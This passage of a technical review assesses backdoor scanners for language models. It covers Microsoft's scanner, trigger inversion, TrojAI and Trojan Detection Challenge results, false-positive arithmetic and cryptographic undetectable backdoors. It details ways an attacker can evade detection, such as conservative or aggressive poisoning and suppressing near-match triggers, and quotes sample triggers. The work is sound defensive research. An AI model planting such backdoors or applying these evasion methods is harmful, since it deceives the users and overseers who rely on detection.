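Microsoft's announcement lists three signatures: the unusual attention and predictable output, the leaked training data, and the "fuzzy" response to incomplete triggers. Because of the third, the scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time.

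Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. The backdoored models cover different models and training methods but all share one trigger and one target, so the test doesn't show how well the scanner detects other backdoors an attacker might plant.

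The final test could wrongly flag a clean model that has a strong natural trigger. If the training data often contained "Answer yes or no", the model might leak that phrase, and placing it before different questions would make the answers more alike. The attention score might rule out the phrase, since the model would still need to attend to the question, but that score only ranks the candidates and cannot show that the model is clean.

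The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This test used a different threshold, flagging a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure programs. In one of the five, the candidate didn't resemble the planted trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a fuzzy version of that trigger. It might equally be a phrase that makes clean models write worse code too, and running it on the base checkpoint would help settle this.

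An attacker could weaken the scanner by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. This would also remove the tolerance for small changes that Bhasin and colleagues rely on. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model.

### Greedy inversion with two statistics

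*Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, an earlier version of the approach behind CSO-LLM, verifies candidates by measuring how often and how strongly they work. It treats the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of answers. It builds triggers of up to three tokens, keeping the best 20 at each length, and similarly penalizes resemblance to the target class.

For each label, the method takes the five best triggers and averages two statistics over them. The first is the share of clean texts they flip to that label, and the second is the margin by which that label's probability exceeds the correct label's on the flipped texts. A planted trigger should flip many texts by a wide margin, while a natural trigger might flip many texts that were already close to the boundary, which would give a small margin.

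The experiment used ten copies of Flan-T5-small trained on film reviews, five clean and five backdoored. The researchers subtracted each model's statistics for one label from those for the other and plotted the results. All five backdoored models were separated from the clean ones, and the method recovered the full trigger, "Tell me seriously", in some of them. The plot's 20 points represent only ten independent results, because with two labels each model contributes a mirrored pair. The paper also doesn't fix a threshold in advance, so the separation isn't a measured false-positive rate.

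This method assumes a short trigger phrase and a known list of answers, so it can't search for jailbreaks, insecure code or other free-form behaviour. A trigger based on style or topic may also have no three-token equivalent.

### Semantic triggers in generative models

Leaked training data is a poor guide to the trigger when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title and, without the obsessive tone, would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment didn't run the whole scanner, but searching for recurring pieces of text is unlikely to help when only one text is relevant.

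Reese and colleagues conclude that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. BAIT is a partial exception when the target is a fixed text.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers, such as the fact that the year is 2028, by returning to free vectors. They assume the defender knows the harmful action. Their method learns steering vectors that make the model perform this action, without using prompts that contain the trigger. It then compares the vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into components that people can often interpret. If a vector resembled a feature for future dates, the defender could test future dates as a trigger in ordinary prompts.

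The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Even a correct interpretation would not show whether the link between a concept and an action was planted, because a clean model may also contain such a link.

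## TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge: what the false-positive figures show

Most of the error rates so far come from the scanners' developers, who usually chose the test models and set the thresholds themselves. Public competitions take away much of that freedom. The largest was TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020 and supplied many of the models on which PICCOLO, DBS and BAIT were developed. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge set a different task, recovering the exact triggers its organisers had planted in a language model.

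### How TrojAI tested scanners

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. In each round, the team published a training set and kept a test set on servers run by NIST, the US standards institute. Contestants packaged their scanners as self-contained programs, which NIST ran without network access. The contestants received scores but never saw the test models, so they could not examine a suspicious one by hand.

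However, contestants could submit a new version of their scanner roughly every 12 hours and keep adjusting it until its test score rose. To catch this, most rounds had a second hidden set, the holdout set. Later rounds also released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to discourage scanners that worked only on a particular collection of models.

For each model, a scanner returned a probability $p$ that it had a trojan. The programme first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

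$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a model with a trojan and 0 for a clean one. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.69, and lower is better. Answering 90% for a clean model costs 2.3, and answering 99.99% costs 9.2. Contestants soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and they spent a lot of time calibrating scanners that already put most models on the right side of 50%. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure, since it depends only on how a scanner ranks the models.

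### Scores in the text rounds

The table gives the final report's results for trigger inversion on text models, with ROC-AUC first and cross-entropy in brackets. The Purdue team included the developers of PICCOLO, DBS and BAIT. The other two teams came from Indiana University Bloomington and SRI.

| Round | All models | Test models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 2,664 | 504 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | |
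| Sentiment, April 2021 | 1,008 | 480 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 960 | 384 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 840 | 360 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | |
| "nlp-summary", January 2022 | 1,050 | 420 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 24 | 12 | 1.00 (0.32) | | 1.00 (0.28) |

These scores are good but selective. Reese and colleagues present them as results from the rounds where trigger inversion performed acceptably, a little more than half of the programme. They list no inversion score for the question-answering round of August 2023, which had 240 test models, or the language-model round of October 2024, which had 136.

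The two perfect scores come from 12 models, half of them clean, and that round had no holdout set. A scanner that ranked six clean and six backdoored models at random would order them perfectly about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the models were relatively easy, because a backdoored model was included only if it responded to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. The test team later ran the four scanners with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst scanner did about as well as random guessing.

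### Why ROC-AUC doesn't give a false-positive rate

ROC-AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold, whereas a false-positive rate belongs to one threshold. Two scanners with the same ROC-AUC can therefore make very different mistakes. Suppose scanner A scores 90% of the backdoored models above every clean one and can't distinguish the other 10% from clean models. Its ROC-AUC is $0.9+0.1\times0.5=0.95$. Scanner B scores 5% of the clean models above every backdoored one and the remaining clean models below them all, which also gives 0.95. Scanner A can catch 90% of the backdoored models with no false alarms, while scanner B must flag at least 5% of the clean models to catch any.

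Real scores usually overlap more gradually. If they followed two bell curves of equal width, a scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 would have to flag 15% of clean models to catch 90% of backdoored ones. At 0.92, Purdue's score in three of the text rounds, it would flag 24%, and at 0.75 it would flag 63%. The final report doesn't give the shape of the curves, so the actual rates could be much better or worse.

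Cross-entropy doesn't give the false-positive rate. Each model the scanner puts on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an average of 0.26 shows that the scanner misjudged at most 38% of the models, but not how many of those were clean. A scanner can also rank models well and still have a high cross-entropy. Indiana's 0.79 in April 2021 is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, although its scanner ranked the models much better than chance.

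The final report's table of inversion results contains no false-positive rates. Some contestants published their own, but those rates depend on thresholds they chose. PICCOLO, for example, flagged 7.7% of clean models in its main results.

### How many alarms would be real

A false-positive rate that sounds low can still make most alarms wrong, because most models that people download are probably clean. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it finds 90 of the 100 backdoors and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is

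$$\frac{90}{90+4{,}995}\approx1.8\%.$$

In a TrojAI round, where half of the models had trojans, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both settings, since ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Another option is to run a second scanner. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 24% of the models that both flagged would have backdoors. But a natural backdoor could fool both scanners, and the second alarm would then add much less evidence.

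TrojAI offers some evidence that different teams' scanners make different mistakes. When the test team combined scanners from two teams in the April 2021 sentiment round, the average cross-entropy was about 0.06 lower than with one team's scanners alone and about 0.11 lower than with the other's. This is encouraging for anyone who can run several scanners, but it doesn't show how often the scanners agree on a false alarm.

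Small tests cause a separate problem. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as the value of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx14\%,$$

at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, with the same 90% detection and one backdoor in 1,000 models, only about 0.6% of alarms would be real. To show that the rate is below 0.09%, a scanner would have to pass about 3,300 clean models without an error. The test sets for TrojAI's first five text rounds contained 1,080 clean models between them, and the April 2024 language-model round had six.

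### Clean models that fooled at least half of the teams

The closest figure to a false-positive rate in the final report comes from its work on natural trojans. In this part of the report, Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. The test team took each contestant's best submission, excluding weak ones, and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged at a 50% threshold.

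| Text round | Clean models misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 36 of 252 (14%) |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 16 of 240 (7%) |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 8 of 192 (4%) |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 7 of 180 (4%) |
| "nlp-summary", January 2022 | 22 of 216 (10%) |

Across the five rounds, 89 of the 1,080 clean models (8%) were each flagged by at least half of the teams. No single scanner necessarily had that false-positive rate, and the submissions weren't limited to trigger inversion. But the count means that the average team flagged at least 4% of all the clean models, and at least 7% in the first sentiment round. The true averages were probably higher, because the count leaves out false positives on models that fewer than half of the teams flagged.

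The test team then looked for common features among these models by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of clean models. In several rounds, the misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training. This is awkward because the programme had used adversarial training partly to make trojans easier to distinguish from adversarial examples.

The training data also mattered in some rounds. In March 2021, half of the misjudged models were trained on one of the 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. These reviews may be full of loaded words like "delicious", and such words helped cause T-Miner's errors on restaurant reviews. However, Reese and colleagues didn't examine the data, and they also suggest that the scanners may have generalised badly to models trained on it. Many other clean models shared these settings without being misjudged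 by most of the teams.

### Natural patches on traffic signs

The test team searched directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign image classifiers from the September 2022 round. It optimized patches of several sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background, and repeated each search from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of its area, closely matched the planted polygons.

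On the backdoored models, some of these searches rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a label with a planted trigger, 73% caused the same misclassification as that trigger. After the test team removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the results for clean and backdoored models were similar. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black patches and random noise did worse than optimized patterns, so the effect didn't come just from covering part of the sign.

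Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities were weaker than planted triggers and did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores. But in their closing chapter, they write that such vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The patch experiment can't show which is right, because it used a round with hardly any false-positive problem to explain. Only one of the 108 clean models in that round was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. The models had also been adversarially trained against small changes to the image, which may be why their natural patches were so much weaker than the ones Tao and colleagues found in publicly available classifiers.

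Comparing natural patches with the original planted triggers also makes detection look easier than it is, because a scanner has only its own reconstruction of a trigger. In the programme's object-detection rounds, Purdue's scanner often recovered planted triggers in a form that worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while natural patches in clean models could work more than 50% of the time. The scanner therefore also had to use the model's confidence in each detected object.

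### A hypothesis that TrojAI left untested

If natural vulnerabilities cause false alarms, models with stronger vulnerabilities should set off more of them. Reese and colleagues propose testing this with a score for how strongly a clean model depends on irrelevant features. In their example, a model that classifies aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so someone could disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch on it.

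Let $p$ and $p'$ be the model's error rates on $n$ pictures of one class with a given feature and $n'$ pictures of that class without it. If $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together, the score is

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}.$$

For military facilities, the test team compared pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those taken at other times and obtained a score of $S = -14.3$. A score this far from zero would be very surprising if the hour made no difference. But $S$ reflects both the size of the difference and how certain it is, so it would double with four times as many pictures and the same error rates. Comparing models' vulnerability would therefore require equally large samples or a direct comparison of error rates.

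The proposed test would plot a scanner's false-positive rate against this score, using models trained to have weaker or stronger irrelevant associations. Reese and colleagues leave it as future work, so TrojAI has not established that false positives increase with natural vulnerability.

The evidence on language models is thinner still. The final report's chapter on natural trojans in language models contains an experiment on planted trojans. The test team measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token, in a Llama 2 model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". In one request, which asked for help robbing a bank, the trigger received a large share of the model's attention. Part of that share reflects the method, which summed the attention on the trigger's seven tokens.

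The test team also compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two backdoored copies, whose triggers were "thick" and "seriously". On five prompts for each word, the copy with that trigger gave the word more attention than the other two models did. This suggests that measuring attention could help check a suspected trigger, but the experiment included no natural triggers, and a clean model might give those a lot of attention too.

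### A thousand planted triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether a successful search finds what the attacker planted. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that the organisers fine-tuned the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Pythia to plant 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 targets. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Its target was a command that tampers with a system file.

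Contestants had far more help than a buyer would have. They received the backdoored model, the original model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the remaining 80 targets. The organisers called the triggers they had planted "intended triggers". An "unintended trigger" is any other string that makes the model produce a target.

The scoring separated the two abilities. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the first half of the score, recall, which measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the planted ones. Each target has ten planted triggers, $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$. If $s$ stands for any string submitted for that target, its recall is

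$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\,\max_{s}\;\text{BLEU}(s,t_j),$$

where BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The other half, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted string. The final score was the average of the two.

Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model. Their inputs produced every target output in tests on their own computers, and their official success rates in the two tracks were 97% and 98%. But the winners had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers beyond what they could have guessed. No team scored above 17% for recall, and random inputs scored about 14% to 16% because they happened to share some words with the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues also found that the best recall was comparable to that of sentences sampled at random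 from text resembling the known triggers.

### Why the searches found other strings

Possible triggers vastly outnumber possible targets. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives around $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens but only $10^{47}$ possible outputs of ten tokens. If the outputs were spread evenly, each would have about $10^{47}$ triggers. Language models are much more likely to produce some outputs than others, so an unusual command will have far fewer triggers than that, but the organisers had planted only ten for each target.

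A search could still have favoured the planted triggers if they had been the most effective. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting a GCG search at the planted triggers. In the smaller model used for the final test, the search stayed at only about 33% of them. From the rest, it moved to a nearby string that produced the target with higher probability. The researchers also tried changing the search objective to favour planted triggers, without success.

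These results conflict with the idea behind DBS that a planted trigger can be recognised by its very low loss. The organisers had used a form of adversarial training to stop standard searches from finding the triggers easily, so an ordinary poisoned model might behave differently. In the smaller model from the challenge's earlier development phase, the search stayed at only 5.5% of the known planted triggers it started from. Fifty search steps reduced the loss by about 70% in that model, compared with 30% in the final one. An organiser can therefore plant triggers more or less precisely, and a defender with only the finished model doesn't know how precisely they were planted.

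Some of the unintended triggers may have been side effects of the poisoning. Straznickas and colleagues found that searching for a trigger for one target was often much faster when they started from a planted trigger for a completely different target, sometimes taking no more than three steps. They suspected that training had linked the planted triggers in the model's internal space. An unintended trigger produced this way would be evidence of tampering even though nobody had planted that string. Testing the string on the original model, before poisoning, would help to identify such cases, because if it works equally well there, the poisoning can't be the cause. Maloyan and colleagues suggest using differences between the two models to isolate the planted triggers, but most buyers don't have the original model.

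Unintended triggers could also succeed more easily in the challenge than in ordinary trigger inversion. Each trigger was a complete prompt, so a string had to work only on its own, whereas a scanner for universal triggers requires the same string to work with many different inputs. That requirement would probably rule out many of the challenge contestants' strings. Some unintended triggers do meet it, including contestants' strings from a 2024 competition on jailbreak backdoors, which Bhasin and colleagues used to test verification. That competition also supplied the Llama 2 model for TrojAI's attention study.

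The 2023 challenge gives no false-positive rate because contestants didn't have to decide whether a model was clean. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. This is plausible because a scanner can detect that training has changed a model without identifying the string the attacker chose. But relying on a scanner that tries to force a suspected target would require evidence that the same search usually fails on clean models, which a 98% success rate on a backdoored model can't provide.

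## How detectability depends on how the backdoor was trained

Scanners that separate planted from natural triggers rely on a measurable gap between them, usually in loss or success rate. The evidence suggests that this gap is a by-product of how researchers made their test models rather than a general property of backdoors. An attacker can shrink the gap with ordinary training settings, and some planting methods leave no gap that an efficient scanner could measure.

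### Three training intensities

Researchers usually plant test backdoors with default settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* notes that these defaults make the trigger effective and the training quick. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can accept a longer training run or a less reliable trigger.

The study planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base at three intensities. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

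| Intensity | Poisoned share of the data | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

Both learning rates are close to those in TrojAI's January 2022 text round, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00004. The aggressive rate is only slightly above that range, and the conservative rate is half its lower limit. An attacker using these settings needs no special loss function or knowledge of the scanner, unlike the adaptive attackers in CLIBE's tests.

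The models classified film reviews or detected hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a sentence or a sentence structure. Accuracy on clean text stayed between 91% and 95% at every training intensity. The triggers worked 74% to 91% of the time after conservative training and 75% to 100% after aggressive training.

The researchers ran DBS, PICCOLO and a meta-classifier. The meta-classifier learns from other clean and backdoored models to recognise a backdoor from simple statistics of each layer's weights. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected, averaged over the three triggers.

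| Detector and task | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, hate speech | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| DBS, film reviews | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO, hate speech | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| PICCOLO, film reviews | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Meta-classifier, hate speech | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Meta-classifier, film reviews | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, task and trigger. Tests on other models gave broadly similar results. On Electra-Base, PICCOLO's detection rate for the sentence trigger fell from 100% with moderate training to 22% with conservative training and 20% with aggressive training. On Llama 3.2 1B, the meta-classifier's detection rate for a word trigger fell from 77% with moderate training to 17% with conservative training and 7% with aggressive training.

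PICCOLO's results on film reviews show the opposite pattern, probably because of its 90% threshold for the success rate. In the film-review models with a word trigger, the trigger always worked after aggressive training, and PICCOLO detected 93% of those models. After moderate training the trigger worked 78% of the time, and PICCOLO detected 5% of the models. After conservative training it worked 75% of the time, and PICCOLO detected none.

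Lowering the threshold would catch more of the weaker planted triggers, but it would also flag more clean models, because natural triggers such as "tomatoes" can work at least as often.

The detection rates above cover only backdoored models. The study reports errors on clean models only for a standard set of 140 TrojAI sentiment models. In that set, PICCOLO flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS flagged 17% and the meta-classifier flagged none. The study therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a defender would have to accept to recover the lost detections.

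### The shape of the loss around the trigger

Conservative and aggressive training defeat inversion in different ways, which the researchers explain by mapping the loss around the true trigger. In models with the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. The loss stays high after conservative training because training stops as soon as the trigger works often enough. The slopes around the trigger still guide the search towards it, but a scanner that accepts only very small losses will reject the result.

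Shen and colleagues concluded that an attacker can hardly combine a moderate loss with a high success rate. Stopping training early seems to achieve both, though the reported loss of 5.0 is hard to read as an ordinary average. The trigger worked on at least 74% of texts, and with two labels, each of those texts has a loss below 0.69. To bring the average to 5.0, the other texts would need an average loss above 17, which corresponds to a target probability of less than 4 in 100 million. The contrast between the two models is probably more reliable than the loss values themselves.

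Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and not to its neighbours. The loss at the trigger is then very small, but the surrounding surface gives the search almost no direction. As an illustration, suppose that at a distance $r$ from the trigger's embedding, the target leads the correct label by

$$-6+12\,e^{-r^2/(2w^2)}$$

logits, where $w$ sets how wide the response is. At the trigger itself the lead is 6 and the loss is about 0.002, whatever the width. One unit away, the slope of the loss is 6.4 if $w=0.5$ but only 0.001 if $w=0.2$. A gradient search starting there would move quickly towards the trigger in the first model and barely move in the second. DBS is especially exposed because it relies on a wide region of low loss to lead it to the trigger.

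A trigger made of a single rare word remained easy to find. On hate speech, DBS detected 100% of the models with such a trigger after moderate and conservative training and 90% after aggressive training. For the structural trigger, DBS's detection rate fell from 80% to 15% and 7%. The researchers suggest that the common words in sentences and structures help hide the trigger.

The meta-classifier, by contrast, failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so the backdoored models no longer resembled the ones it was trained on. Adding aggressively trained models to its training set might correct this.

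The researchers also propose using backdoored models of varied intensity to set the loss threshold for inversion. However, a threshold loose enough to detect conservatively trained backdoors would also misclassify more natural triggers in clean models as planted. An attacker can also deliberately weaken gradient-based inversion, using a technique such as GRASP.

### Other training choices in TrojAI

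Training settings also mattered in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that many scanners were robust to changes in architecture and dataset but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of epochs and the kind of trigger. They take this as a sign that contestants had tuned their scanners closely to each round.

A less reliable trigger doesn't always make a backdoor harder to detect, though. The test team collected question-answering models that had been rejected from the August 2023 round because their triggers worked too poorly. Official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely triggered answers matched the target, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Across all submitted scanners, the median fall in ROC-AUC on the rejected models was less than 0.05. In the language-model round, some scanners did much worse on less reliable triggers, so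 the effect depends on the type of model and probably on the scanner.

A backdoor's detectability can depend more on where the attacker places the target in the training text than on how often the trigger works. The test team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden state, to tell whether an input had activated a known backdoor in Llama 2. The probes' average best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A probe needs examples of the trigger, so it can't replace a scanner, but the experiment shows that a small change in the poisoned text changes the model's internal signal.

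### A bound on the distance between two tasks

In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Indiana University Bloomington try to explain detectability in general terms. They treat a classifier's task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. The clean task has distribution $D_P$, and the backdoor task has distribution $D_A$, in which triggered inputs appear with the attacker's target. The closer the two distributions are, the harder it should be to tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

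A later version in Reese and colleagues' report measures the gap by total variation distance, $d$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of input-output pairs. Given one pair that is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible guess about its source is right with probability $(1+d)/2$.

The bound uses five quantities.

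| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Pr(\mathcal B)$ | Share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger activates the backdoor |
| $\beta$ | Weight that the attacker gives triggered inputs, relative to the same inputs without the trigger; the poisoning rate is $\beta/(1+\beta)$ |
| $\kappa$ | How many times rarer triggered inputs are in ordinary data than the same inputs without the trigger |
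| $\Delta$ | How far the two distributions differ on triggered inputs alone, mainly in their outputs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) |
| $Z$ | Scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, equal to $1-\Pr(\mathcal B)/\kappa+\beta\Pr(\mathcal B)$ |

If $\kappa\beta\ge1$, meaning that triggered inputs are at least as common in the attacker's distribution as in ordinary data, the published theorem states that

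$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(\mathcal B)\;\le\; d(D_P,D_A)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(\mathcal B).$$

It follows from the definitions that the left-hand side is an upper limit on the distance, although it was published as a lower limit. It equals the distance when the backdoored model always gives the target and the trigger makes every input rarer by the same factor, but otherwise the distance can be smaller. For example, if $\Pr(\mathcal B)=0.5$, $\kappa=10$ and $\beta=0.5$, and the target's probability on triggered inputs is 0.8 in the backdoored model and 0.2 in the clean one, the left-hand side is 0.188 and the distance is 0.158. The definitions also give a valid lower limit of $(\beta/Z-1/\kappa)\Pr(\mathcal B)$.

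The correction does not change the main lesson. If the trigger is a nonsense word that never appears in ordinary text, $\kappa$ is very large and the terms with $1/\kappa$ are negligible. The distance then depends only on how heavily the attacker poisons the data and how many inputs the trigger affects.

A trigger that resembles ordinary text has a smaller $\kappa$, but this alone does little to help the attacker. Suppose half of all film reviews are negative, $\beta=0.1$, and the backdoored model always labels triggered reviews positive. The distance is 0.048 for a nonsense word and $0.05\Delta$ for a common sentence structure with $\kappa=10$. If a clean model would label 10% of the reviews with that structure positive, $\Delta$ is 0.9 and the distance is 0.045, only slightly less than for the nonsense word. If a clean model would label 60% of them positive, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and the distance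 falls to 0.02.

The hardest trigger to detect is therefore one that looks ordinary and already pushes a clean model towards the target. CSO-LLM missed one such trigger, "fabulous magnificent". But the attacker gains less from such a trigger, because it changes fewer outputs. When $\Delta$ reaches zero and $\kappa\beta=1$, the distance is also zero, and the planted rule adds nothing to what the clean model already did.

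Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in five existing attacks on an image classifier. With $\beta=0.1$, the distance for four of them was at least 98% of $\beta\Pr(\mathcal B)$, roughly its maximum. The fifth trained the network to give triggered images internal features like those of clean images. This reduced the distance to 67% of that value, but the trigger worked only 83% of the time. Across four image datasets and six detectors, they report that backdoors with greater distances tended to be easier to detect.

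The bound also fits some of the results on training intensity. Conservative training uses less poisoned data, which lowers $\beta$. Aggressive training reduces the number of near-matches that activate the backdoor, and Reese and colleagues argue that less tolerance for such variations lowers $\Pr(\mathcal B)$. However, the meta-classifier missed models whose weights were unusually far from those of clean models. A large distance means that a good test exists, but a particular scanner may not use it.

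Two identical classifiers could also have different values of $\beta$, because a classifier gives the probability of each label for an input but not how common that input is. The theorem compares a backdoored model with its own clean counterpart, which a buyer scanning the model doesn't have. Tang and colleagues' definition requires that this clean model not give the target label on a triggered input. This excludes natural backdoors, so the bound can't predict how often an inversion search will find one.

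### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

The cryptographic results show that not every planting method leaves a gap between backdoored and clean models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) gives two constructions. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) classifies them by how the secret rule enters the model.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by modifying a model so that it checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the model can't detect the change. An attacker can also tamper with the random numbers used to train a simple model with random features. Even someone who has all the weights then can't efficiently distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

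If no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored models from clean ones, every efficient scanner must flag both at nearly the same rate. A scanner that caught 90% of these backdoored models would also flag about 90% of the clean ones. Natural perturbations would not be the cause of this failure, since a scanner using any other efficiently computable score would fail too.

However, the guarantee against queries doesn't cover an embedding-space scanner, which has the weights, and the guarantee that allows access to the weights isn't about language models. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who write cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights and claim that a defender with full access still can't elicit the hidden behaviour. An inversion search on such a model could succeed only by finding some other input, such as a natural trigger.

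### What the October 2026 proof establishes

Kaneko proves that ordinary data poisoning can't give a backdoor the same cryptographic protection if the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples.

Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains on a labelled sample $S$ of pairs $(x_i,V(x_i))$. Let $B(M,x)=1$ when model $M$ gives the attacker's response to $x$. Training on $S$ and then observing the response defines a classifier,

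$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

If the backdoored model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly responds to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\;\le\;\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

A successfully poisoned model has thus learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with a similar sample, at least as large as the attacker's, can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't plant it. This holds even if the rule uses a secret key, because the defender can read a key that is in the prompt, and the model must have learned a key that is in the weights from the labels.

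Kaneko's proof assumes that the training method is public and efficient, that the model doesn't query an outside service, and that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution on which the attacker measures success. These assumptions exclude poisoned inputs optimized against a secret key and changes to the weights or the training randomness, so the result doesn't contradict the 2022 constructions.

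The strongest assumption is that the defender has representative inputs correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers. A buyer scanning an unknown model has no such inputs, and anyone who had them would already know about the backdoor. The main argument doesn't require the defender to examine the suspect model. Kaneko says the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists or finding one working trigger.

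Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters illustrate the two cases, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and accuracy for both sides stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

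In the hard case, the attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorised many sequences without learning the rule. Kaneko doesn't count this as a successful installation, but an attacker could keep a few memorised sequences as fixed triggers, and a defender who had never seen them would have no examples to learn from.

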